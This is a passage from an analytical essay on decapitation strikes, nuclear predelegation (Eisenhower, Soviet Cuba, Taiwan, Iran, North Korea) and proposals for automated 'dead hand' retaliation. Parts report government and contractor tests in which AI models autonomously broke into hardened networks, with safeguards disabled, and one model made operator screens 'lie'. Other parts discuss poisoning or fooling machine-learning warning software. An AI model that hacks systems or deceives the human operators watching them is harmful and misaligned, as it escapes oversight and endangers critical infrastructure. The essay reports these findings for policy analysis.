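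The strongest official result, dated 1 December 2026, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the successes as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Just months earlier, in April, the institute had reported that a model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

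The models began on a machine connected to the network but had no login. They had to gain control of the company's research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. They tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

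A military command network should be harder to attack than the test network. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

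The test also left out getting into the network from outside. Many command networks aren't connected to the internet, so an attacker might need to bribe a technician or plant a doctored piece of equipment. The Stuxnet sabotage program, exposed in 2010, reached an Iranian enrichment plant that was not online, so such an attack is possible. But gaining this kind of access is slow, and cheaper hacking doesn't remove the need for it.

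Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested AI models on industrial control equipment, which resembles a radar station's power supply more than an office network does. The models achieved all eight goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model breached the network's edge and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. Booz Allen set the goals and ran the test itself. The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and a carefully run command centre should at least have changed the default passwords.

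Known attacks outside the laboratory have been cruder. The NCSC has recorded several break-ins with autonomous hacking tools since September 2026, but the attackers exploited simple faults such as guessable passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. But the agency sees a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences don't improve. Haigh expects that in 2027, models anyone can download will match the two Astra models' hacking ability.

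None of these tests measured how long the victim would stay cut off, which is the important figure for a decision on war. The 15 hours and the 16 minutes are the attacker's working time. An attacker could do that work unnoticed weeks before a war, then cut the links when the first missiles land. The victim's reply would then depend on whether engineers, radio operators or couriers could restore contact before the forces were lost.

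### Forged orders and false warnings

An attacker who can't cut a communications link may be able to send false information through it. A forged order or a doctored radar picture does harm when somebody believes it, and seeing too many fakes can also make people doubt a real message.

The known attempts to impersonate leaders with AI have so far been clumsy. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a news channel's website that showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. He replied with his own video the same day, and no units are known to have obeyed the fake. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to at least three foreign ministers, apparently without success.

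Armed forces protect nuclear orders with codes, so a convincing imitation of a leader's voice should not be enough to launch a missile. The conversations before an order are less protected. After the February attack, a forged video of Khamenei giving instructions might have prolonged doubt about whether he was alive and delayed a successor, who can't take command until others accept that the post is vacant.

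Warning software has weaknesses of its own. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes two ways to attack machine learning. An enemy can craft an input, such as an altered image, that the software confidently misidentifies, or tamper with the training data so that the software learns the wrong thing. Horowitz and his co-authors knew of no full solution to crafted inputs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still lists manipulation by adversaries as a weakness of the most advanced systems. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model found that it could send commands to machinery and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". No public test has done this to a military warning network.

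AI-generated forgeries mostly increase the time leaders need to make a decision and don't change how much time they have. Leaders have to check who is speaking, perhaps over a second channel or in person. An extra ten minutes could be decisive if missiles will destroy their forces in fifteen, but would hardly matter to a government that has days. Delegating the decision wouldn't avoid the problem, since an officer or a machine might receive the same false information.

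### What AI can do for the defender

Software that picks out one man's routine from millions of camera images might also detect an army's preparations for an attack. Horowitz and his co-authors expect automation, used well, to process warnings faster and carry orders over damaged networks, which would give leaders more time. But Iran lacked only the hour of the attack, so better warning of preparations would not have been enough. The Israeli jets were in the air for hours, so a defender that recognised the operation at take-off might have had time to empty the compound. Iran's damaged air defences made that less likely.

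AI could also make warnings more believable. Suppose that an enemy attacks on one day in 10,000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.09.$$

If better software cuts false alarms by 90 percent, the share of alarms that signal a real attack rises to about 0.50, so leaders who believed every alarm would still be wrong about half the time. But on a day without an alarm, the chance of an attack in this invented example is about one in a million. This might calm a government that would otherwise strike first out of fear, if it trusts the system and the enemy hasn't blinded the system.

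Network defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect intruders and respond to them automatically. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is developing an AI-powered cyber shield, according to CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI 'unstoppable force'*. These are mostly plans, and no comparable public result shows AI restoring a command network under attack.

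Distance also still protects the defender. AI doesn't make missiles fly faster, and aircraft carriers and tanker aircraft still take days or weeks to assemble. A missile launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Horowitz and colleagues say this limits what AI could do against mobile missiles, because the attacker must track them until the weapon lands.

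An attacker could get around that limit by changing a weapon's course in flight. Israeli officials claim to have done this in June 2025, and a former officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the strike on Hajizadeh followed him from an office to a nearby apartment. In other accounts he died in a bunker, so this is weak evidence. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find and destroy a nuclear arsenal even if the attacker had an AI far more intelligent than people.

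### How far the first premise holds

The table sets out what each method does to the victim and how good the evidence is.

| Method | Less warning | Fewer people able to decide | Less time for a useful reply | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating leaders | lets the attacker choose the hour | main effect | little | killings demonstrated; AI's part reported by Israel |
| Planning many strikes | only if forces are already in place | if leaders are in several places | main effect, through lost launchers | strikes demonstrated; AI's part reported by American sources |
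| Drones from nearby | main effect, minutes instead of hours | people outside shelters | aircraft and launchers in the open | attacks demonstrated; AI's part reported by Ukraine |
| Cyber attack | if radars or phones fail | only while links are down | only if forces are lost meanwhile | AI break-ins demonstrated in tests; effect on command systems forecast |
| Forgery | can hide an attack or invent one | may delay a successor | none, but checking uses it up | software errors demonstrated; forged war orders forecast |

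Locating leaders is the method that bears most on the first premise, and its effect depends heavily on how many people can decide. Suppose that five people in five places could each lawfully take over, and that an attacker has an even chance of killing or isolating each one. The chance of getting all five is $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent. If AI raises the chance for each person to 0.8, the total rises to about 33 per cent. With ten people it falls back to about 11 per cent. If all five attend the same meeting, though, one strike at odds of 0.8 could remove everybody. (The figures are invented, and they assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which hacked lists of fallback sites would make less likely.)

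Iran is close to the best case for an attacker, but several people who could stand in for Khamenei survived the first day. The premise therefore looks true of a state where one person decides and nobody else can take over, or where all the possible successors are in one building. It is still a forecast for a state with several successors in different places.

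## Orders given in advance to subordinates

A government that could lose all its leaders in one attack can tell its officers beforehand what to do if that happens. The United States did this with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and Taiwan, Iran and North Korea have such arrangements today. They range from letting a platoon defend a beach to providing for a nuclear strike on an enemy's headquarters.

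### The parts of an advance order

Any predelegation has four parts. Somebody holds the authority, perhaps a single general or perhaps every unit in the army. The authority takes effect under a set condition, such as an attack, a loss of contact with the government, or both. It covers only some kinds of force. It ends when a superior cancels it, contact returns, or a set time runs out.

Designers of nuclear command systems want weapons that always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that make one goal easier to meet make the other harder. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital makes an unauthorised launch much harder, but it makes the weapon useless if an attack kills everyone who has the code.

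A state that expects decapitation can't count on a leader being there to send the code, so it must either accept that its weapons may fail to fire or let officers fire them without a fresh order. States that don't expect it can put more weight on preventing unauthorized use, because they can rely on a leader to send the code.

Adding holders helps with "always" at first, but the benefit runs out while the risk keeps growing. Suppose that each holder has an even chance of surviving an attack, and one chance in 1,000 of using force wrongly during a crisis. With $k$ holders,

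$$P(\text{at least one survives}) = 1 - 0.5^k, \qquad P(\text{at least one errs}) = 1 - 0.999^k.$$

With one holder, the chance that at least one survives is 50 per cent and the chance of an error is 0.1 per cent. With seven holders, the chances are about 99.2 and 0.7 per cent, and with 31 they are almost 100 and about 3.1 per cent. Going from seven holders to 31 therefore adds less than one percentage point to the chance of survival but more than quadruples the risk of error. These chances are invented, but the numbers of holders come from real cases. Eisenhower had about seven in mind, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards have 31 provincial commands. A state may still want many holders, because a general who survives may be unable to reach every unit.

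### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he gave a broader authorisation, which his officials took more than two years to turn into instructions for commanders. Burr (2001) published the text, with parts still blacked out, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The recipients included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

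A commander could act only after a serious attack, and only if he lacked the time or the means to consult the president. The listed attacks included a submarine firing missiles at the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The list ruled out a nuclear reply to a border skirmish, but an assault on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet bloc armies had overwhelmed the American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

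The force a commander could use depended on the target. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Johnson in a memorandum that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later obtained. Commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets high in the atmosphere or at sea, such as incoming bombers. Eisenhower had considered this "a very much less serious matter" than strikes near civilians, although war plans envisaged thousands of air-defence weapons, according to the archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). For any larger response, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president, short of endangering his own command. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, he could strike the attackers but not automatically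 Soviet territory.

The authority given in advance lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a lawful stand-in. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled on the way to their targets, which would have been impossible with missiles.

Eisenhower objected to drafts that gave local commanders too much discretion. He worried that an officer might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

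The condition about lost contact still looks dangerous. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to try every available channel and to identify spare ones in advance. But once he had established that communication was impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". He could then treat silence as evidence of war, even though a technical failure can also cause silence. The instructions to the Strategic Air Command, as far as they are public, required both that an attack be authenticated by approved procedures and that the Joint Chiefs be out of reach.

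Contact between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed for part of the day. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied nuclear command there, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had delegated his authority to use nuclear weapons to his own subordinates, who often lost contact with Hawaii themselves. In December 1958, Eisenhower had insisted that commanders not delegate this authority further without his specific approval. If Ellsberg was right, more officers held it than Eisenhower knew.

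Kennedy left the instructions in place, and Johnson approved essentially the same ones in March 1964. The Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources as saying that some elements of predelegation still existed in 1998. No commander ever used the authority, but this is only partly reassuring, because even with a 5 per cent yearly risk of misuse, the chance of forty years without any would have been $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 per cent.

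### Soviet commanders in Cuba

In October 1962 Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, most of them for cruise missiles that could reach the American base at Guantanamo, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Commanders there apparently could not fire the longer-range missiles, which threatened American cities, without codes from Moscow. The short-range weapons needed no codes, and historians still disagree about whether officers had permission to use them on their own.

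On 8 September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted permission for General Issa Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, to use the short-range weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. The article *Warsaw Pact* adds a second condition, that all other means of defence had proved insufficient. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed the document. But General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders the same authority orally before they left for Cuba, and other veterans agreed.

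On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, Malinovsky (1962) telegraphed Pliyev to "categorically confirm" that he must not use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive takes this as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would hardly have worried about officers who knew they had no authority. *Warsaw Pact* instead concludes that Pliyev never had authority during the crisis and could not even order the warheads out of storage. The word "confirm" fits that reading better, because it suggests an earlier ban. Five days earlier, Malinovsky had also left the nuclear warheads out of an order to prepare for an invasion. Both accounts could be partly right if officers had received permission in the summer and a ban in October.

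The dispute matters less than it might seem, because Soviet officers were physically able to fire the short-range weapons whatever their orders. The National Security Archive infers that they very probably would have done so if American troops had landed. Keeping them from firing depended on Malinovsky's telegram arriving, which he asked Pliyev to confirm, and on officers obeying it. The telegram dealt only with nuclear weapons, and on the same day Soviet officers shot down the American U-2 without asking Moscow.

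### Taiwan's order to fight without waiting

On 16 December 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry told lawmakers that if an enemy attacked suddenly, all units would carry out their combat missions under "distributed control", without waiting for orders. The Taipei Times notes that the ministry gave no details. The Washington Times (2025) infers that Taiwan's forces could keep fighting even if China jammed their communications or killed the island's political leaders.

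Every unit in Taiwan's military holds this authority, but Taiwan limits when it can be used. When opposition lawmakers asked whether it presupposed that war had already broken out, the defence minister, Wellington Koo, replied that it "applies only after our forces have come under attack" (Chung, 2025, *Questions surround Taiwan’s decentralised military model*). The authority covers whatever force a unit's assigned mission requires. The ministry has not published which weapons that includes or how the authority ends.

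The first minutes of an invasion might be hard to recognise because Chinese forces operate around Taiwan almost every day. A senior Taiwanese intelligence officer, Lieutenant General Hsieh Jih-sheng, warned lawmakers that a Chinese patrol could turn into an attack too quickly for frontline troops to wait for instructions. Shu Hsiao-huang, a researcher at a government-funded institute, pointed to the opposite danger, that China may stage some incidents to provoke a miscalculation, so leaders have to tell an isolated clash from the start of a war. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that lawmakers had already asked Koo in June 2024 what the ministry meant by a "first strike". Ying-yu Lin, a professor of strategic studies, wants the ministry to settle in advance exactly when troops may open fire.

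Armand Tan, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, objects for a different reason. A company under attack by drones may need help from an electronic warfare unit but can't ask for it if its communications are down. He calls the policy "a deployment for defeat". He may be too pessimistic, since a unit that keeps firing on its own surely does more than one that waits for orders. But an advance order only authorizes a unit to act and doesn't make it able to act well.

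Taiwan's 2026 military exercises included "backbriefs", in which subordinates explain to their commander how they intend to carry out a mission so that he can correct misunderstandings (Focus Taiwan, *2026 Han Kuang drills test key U.S. military rehearsals*, 2026). Eisenhower had sent Gates to his commanders for much the same reason. In August Taiwan limited internet access for the first time during the exercises, which Lee (2026), in *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility*, describes as a test of commanders' ability to improvise in combat.

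### Who ordered Iran's launches

Iran designed its decentralised command to survive an invasion. Saddam Hussein's government collapsed within 26 days in 2003, and according to Riboua, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, the Iranian general Mohammad Ali Jafari drew lessons from this when he reorganised the Revolutionary Guards. RFE/RL explains that each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command, so that a province cut off from Tehran can fight on. Iranians call this mosaic defence. State media described a "large, dispersed militia force" that would wear an invader down (The National, 2026).

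No invader came in 2026. Instead, Iranian forces fired missiles and drones at neighbouring states, a much broader use of force than defending their own provinces. Two officials said that this happened without central direction. In an interview reported by Arab Times, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the attack on Oman "was not our choice" and that the government had already told the forces to be careful about their targets. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to the neighbours and said that the armed forces had acted on their own authority after losing their leader and commanders. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports that he described a kind of "fire at will" authority.

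Both men had a reason to blame absent commanders. The Middle East Forum doubts their account and points out that Iran struck four Gulf states within hours. Still, the leaders may have planned to attack states with American bases and left the hour and exact targets to local commanders, one of whom may have added Oman. *Iran activates its Decentralised Mosaic Defence doctrine* (Aris, 2026) reports similar speculation that a regional command struck an Omani port on instructions written before the war.

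Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told the Financial Times that local commanders had a good sense of what to do without orders but in practice still needed some means of command (*Military briefing*, 2026). He suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones, messengers or a military fibre-optic network.

Iran was already at war with its attackers, so delegation mattered in this case for the decision to widen the war to the Gulf. Iran's leaders would have had good reasons to consider Oman, their mediator, separately, but if officials' accounts are accurate, nobody in Tehran had the chance to do so.

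### What North Korea's law and constitution provide

North Korea enacted its clause on automatic nuclear strikes in September 2022. Its revised constitution of 2026 does not require a nuclear launch if an enemy kills Kim Jong Un, although press reports often confused it with the earlier clause and implied that it did.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command and control system "in danger". The Arms Control Association reports in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that such a provision had not appeared before and seemed meant to deter a decapitation strike. The strike follows a plan decided in advance, and its targets include "the starting point of provocation and the command", as quoted by We Are The Mighty.

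The condition requires only danger to the command system, so it could be met while Kim was alive and still in contact with his forces. A conventional attack might be enough. The clause doesn't specify who would launch the weapons or how anyone could call off the strike. "Automatically" could describe officers carrying out a prepared plan as well as a machine making the decision. APLN, in *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, judges that Kim alone still holds command and that the body created to assist him has only a nominal role.

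A separate part of the law lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. One is a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership that has happened or is imminent. Kim could therefore order a pre-emptive nuclear strike if he expected an attempt on his life, without delegating authority to anyone.

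Article 89 of North Korea's constitution, which parliament revised in March 2026, gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim, and allows him to delegate their use to the state nuclear command organisation. The article leaves him to decide when the organisation may use them, how much force it may use and when it must stop. It doesn't show that he has delegated anything. South Korea's government released the revised text in May, and North Korea posted it in full on 10 November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*).

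The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) uses "should" delegate in its commentary but "may" in its translation of the article. *Quick Take*, a 38 North briefing by specialists on North Korea, also uses "may". The difference is large, since "should" would come close to an instruction.

The two organisations also disagree about how new the delegation is. The Institute for the Study of War describes the article as North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command, and as a possible response to South Korean plans to strike missile launchers and leaders. 38 North thinks the article probably publicises arrangements that had existed for years, and that the 2022 law already contained them. The revision came only weeks after the attack on Iran, but if 38 North is right, North Korea had planned how to respond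 to a decapitation attack well before then.

### Defending an island and starting a nuclear war

The table sets out the terms of each order as far as they are public.

| Order | Who holds it | What releases it | Force covered | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1957–64 | a few top commanders | a serious attack, with no time or means to reach the president | nuclear weapons, with limits by target | contact with the president or a stand-in |
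| Soviet draft for Cuba, unsigned | the commander in Cuba | an American invasion and no contact with Moscow | short-range nuclear weapons | Moscow banned their use on 27 October |
| Taiwan, 2025 | every unit | a sudden attack on its forces | assigned combat missions | not published |
| Iran, 2026, as officials describe it | local commanders | loss of central command | missiles and drones, some at neighbours | an order to halt, with disputed effect |
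| North Korea, 2022 law | not named | an attack that endangers nuclear command | nuclear strikes under a prepared plan | not stated |
| North Korea, 2026 constitution | nuclear command organisation, if Kim delegates | left to Kim | nuclear forces | left to Kim |

A Taiwanese unit that fires on troops coming ashore is defending itself in a war that China has already begun. Its government would almost certainly have ordered it to fire, but that order could arrive after the unit had been overrun. Delegating the decision in advance lets the unit fire in time. The most likely mistake is firing on a patrol that was not attacking. That could start a war, but both governments could still hold back after one exchange of fire.

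North Korea's clause commits it to escalate far beyond its enemy's attack. A conventional strike on a command bunker could lead to nuclear explosions in South Korea, and then very probably to the destruction of North Korea. In the inequality comparing the gains and losses of delegation, the loss from a wrong use is about as large as it can be. The gain from a right use is also doubtful, because a nuclear strike can't bring back a dead leader and would probably end whatever remained of his government. The case for the clause therefore rests almost entirely on deterrence.

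### Whether delegation deters an attack on leaders

Delegation can deter only an attacker who knows or suspects that it exists, and the American and Soviet arrangements were secret. Outsiders learned of Eisenhower's instructions only in the early 1980s. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject in the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that any such authority existed, and did not correct himself after Bundy advised him to make a statement. Soviet planners may have guessed that it did exist, but Eisenhower evidently wanted to make sure the United States could retaliate, and publicizing the instructions would have caused trouble with allies. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, feared that allied governments would try to restrict American weapons on their soil if they found out.

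Secrecy meant that any authority Pliyev may have had to use short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba could not have deterred an American invasion, though it could have turned one into a nuclear war. American intelligence detected none of the nuclear warheads on the island, and planners discounted the possibility of short-range ones even after a photograph showed a launcher that could fire them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, learned of the warheads thirty years later.

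Iran had publicised its mosaic defence before the United States and Israel attacked. They expected retaliation and seem to have judged it bearable. This is fair evidence that delegating control of conventional forces won't save a leader from an enemy already inclined to strike. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear forces, because nuclear retaliation could be unbearable. Nobody has attacked Kim since North Korea passed its law, but that doesn't show the law prevented an attack, since nobody had attacked him before it either.

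This kind of nuclear threat is also hard to make credible. With Kim dead, his officers would have to decide whether to launch a strike that would probably get them and their families killed, and an attacker might count on them to refuse. The word "automatically" seems meant to remove that doubt, which the Soviet Union tried to do with its partly automatic Perimeter system. But making the threat more convincing also makes a false alarm more dangerous. *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use*, in Lincoln Daily News, cites analysts who warned that delegating launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation.

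As in Schelling's model, South Korea and the United States have to allow for that chance in deciding whether to strike first. If they attacked Kim, they would have a strong reason to destroy his nuclear weapons in the same hour, since there would be no one left to bargain with even if they spared them. The Institute for the Study of War adds that a North Korea confident of its deterrent could be more willing to provoke the South. The clause may well make an attack on Kim less likely in calm times, but it could make everyone more nervous in a crisis.

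### Why stopping is harder than starting

Officers receive a standing order in peacetime, when they can study it and ask questions, but an order to stop has to reach them during a war, possibly over the same communication links whose failure gave them their authority. They also have reason to distrust an order to stop, because an enemy under fire would have a strong motive to forge one.

Numbers make this worse. A single unit can start a war, but a ceasefire needs every unit to stop. Suppose that each of 31 commands has a 95 per cent chance of receiving, believing and obeying an order to halt within a day. If those chances are independent, the chance that all of them stop is

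$$0.95^{31} \approx 0.20.$$

Even at 99 per cent each, the probability is only about 73 per cent. The 95 and 99 per cent figures are invented. The enemy sees missiles still arriving and can't easily tell whether a government broke its word or a lieutenant's radio was broken.

Iran provides the only recent test. Its interim leadership council decided on Friday 6 March 2026 to stop attacking neighbouring countries, and President Pezeshkian said the forces had received the decision. Dozens of attacks followed, including three attempts to hit a Saudi oilfield on Saturday morning, according to The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026). The United Arab Emirates alone reported intercepting 119 drones and 15 ballistic missiles that Saturday, according to To Vima's *Iran Apologises to Gulf States as War Escalates Regionwide*. Hours after Pezeshkian spoke, the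 Revolutionary Guards announced they had struck an American air combat centre near Abu Dhabi.

Some of these attacks may not have broken the order, which allowed strikes on a neighbour if attacks on Iran came from that neighbour's territory. A Guards commander could easily argue that this covered an American air base, but the attack on the Saudi oilfield is harder to explain that way. Some units may not have heard of the order, and others may have ignored it. The Guards traditionally answered to the supreme leader, not the president, and no new supreme leader had yet taken office. *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026) describes a split between leaders who wanted to calm the conflict and hardliners determined to fight on.

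The politicians also wavered. President Trump claimed that Iran had "surrendered" to its neighbours, and Araghchi said that this ended Pezeshkian's offer almost at once. *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (The New Arab) reports that Pezeshkian then retreated from his apology after conservatives criticised it. The continued firing therefore doesn't prove that the central leadership had lost control, because by that evening the leadership may no longer have wanted its own order carried out. *No One Behind the Wheel* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) nevertheless argues that Iranian forces act differently from what Iranian presidents say because the command system was built to work without central direction.

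A month later, on 8 April, Iran did agree to a two-week ceasefire, brokered by Pakistan. The Truth International, in *Iran ceasefire doubts grow amid reports of fragmented IRGC command structure*, relayed claims, which it described as unverified, that Iranian launches continued for hours afterwards. Riboua still doubted whether the surviving government could direct the forces acting in its name. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, interpreted the negotiations as showing a new leadership of Guards officers who were willing to make a deal but bargained hard.

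Unlike Pezeshkian, this leadership commanded the missiles. On 16 April the head of the headquarters responsible for wartime operations met Pakistan's army chief, who was mediating. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026) calls the Iranian officer's involvement in diplomacy highly unusual. His involvement probably made the ceasefire easier to enforce, and it gave officers who had gained independence in the war a say in how it ended. Araghchi had boasted in March that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end", but he may not have expected these officers to share in that decision.

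A time limit would solve part of the problem. If authority lapsed after, say, 24 hours unless somebody renewed it, units that received no further orders would stop fighting instead of continuing. None of the published terms of these orders includes such a limit. A defender has an obvious reason to leave it out, since a unit still under attack and out of contact on the second day would have to stop shooting back.

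## Letting a machine decide to go to war

An officer with authority given in advance can still doubt the evidence and hold fire, whereas a machine with the same authority acts as soon as its data meet a programmed condition. Advocates of automation consider this an advantage because an enemy can't hope for hesitation, but critics consider it the main danger.

### Self-defence, retaliation and advice

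Deeks and colleagues expect states to automate self-defence first in cyber conflict, where an attack can do its damage before any official has read the alert. A program could disconnect the network under attack. It could also break into the attacking computers and disable them, which might amount to a use of force. They would allow such a counter-attack only at the lowest level that stops the attack, and only until a person can assess the situation. An alarm should alert people to what the program is doing, and political and military leaders should decide on anything larger. Used this way, the program gives a government more time to decide. Deeks and colleagues mention in passing that a state might also need an algorithm to decide if its leaders are killed.

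Automated retaliation could involve a state's whole arsenal, and it can't undo the attack that sets it off. In her interview with UVA Law, Deeks gives the example of a nuclear command system that decides on its own when to launch in response to an attack that seems imminent. If the system launched before the enemy did, that would be pre-emption, with the risk of a mistaken first strike.

A decision-support system leaves the order to a person. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, knew of no state that used AI this way in deciding whether to resort to force, except indirectly through intelligence. They imagine a system in which one set of models monitors sensors for missile launches and unusual military traffic, and another searches intelligence reports and news for anomalies. A third set suggests strategies based on the resulting threat analysis. Because each part feeds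 the next, an error in the first could shape every option that reaches the leader. A leader who never questions such a system comes close to letting it decide whether to go to war.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, made the best-known case for automated retaliation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles about 15. An engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected and destroy the command network before a president could respond.

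Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or place missiles close to its enemies so that both sides had reason to negotiate. They found drawbacks in each and added a fourth option, an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose one of the responses the president had already approved, and order forces to carry it out.

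Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed this up as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described their idea more fully in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the chosen response. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy. The system would then match any attack to the closest scenario and order the response chosen for it.

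The proposal has strengths. A president under nuclear attack would have less than ten minutes to decide, on the way to a shelter, without having rehearsed the decision. A choice made calmly over several days could well be better, and it would still stand if the president died. It might also deter more reliably. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested part of the claim about deterrence in 2025 by surveying British members of parliament and the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backed it. But the survey measured opinions about a threat meant to coerce, so it is only indirect evidence about protecting leaders from assassination.

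The need for speed is the weaker part of the argument, at least for the United States, whose missile submarines at sea can survive an attack on the mainland and retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on these submarines means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But automatic retaliation wouldn't stop the missiles already in flight, so it wouldn't prevent those deaths. Retaliating immediately might destroy some weapons the enemy had held back, but that is a much narrower reason for haste.

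A machine might not survive an attack that kills its operators, either. Its sensors, computers and transmitters are targets too, and Lowther and McGiffin themselves expect the enemy to hit the command network first. Its advantages over a general in a bunker who holds written authority are a few minutes' more speed and no risk of refusal.

### The officers inside Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. According to War on the Rocks, once the system is activated, it keeps checking its contact with the leadership. If contact fails, it treats this as evidence that an American attack has killed the leaders. It then launches missiles that carry transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear forces.

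That description leaves out the people who operated the system. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) drew on Soviet veterans, including Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter. In their account, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker only if the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, contact with the General Staff had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The officers then had to launch the command missiles themselves. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

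Lowther and McGiffin quote Hoffman's description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated", but they apply it to what happened after the leadership gave its order. As the veterans describe it, Perimeter was a kind of predelegation, with automatic equipment operating before and after a human choice. It is harder to tell how free that choice was, because the officers' instructions may have been to launch whenever all three conditions held, and nobody can know whether they would have obeyed. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but little public evidence shows who sits in the bunker now.

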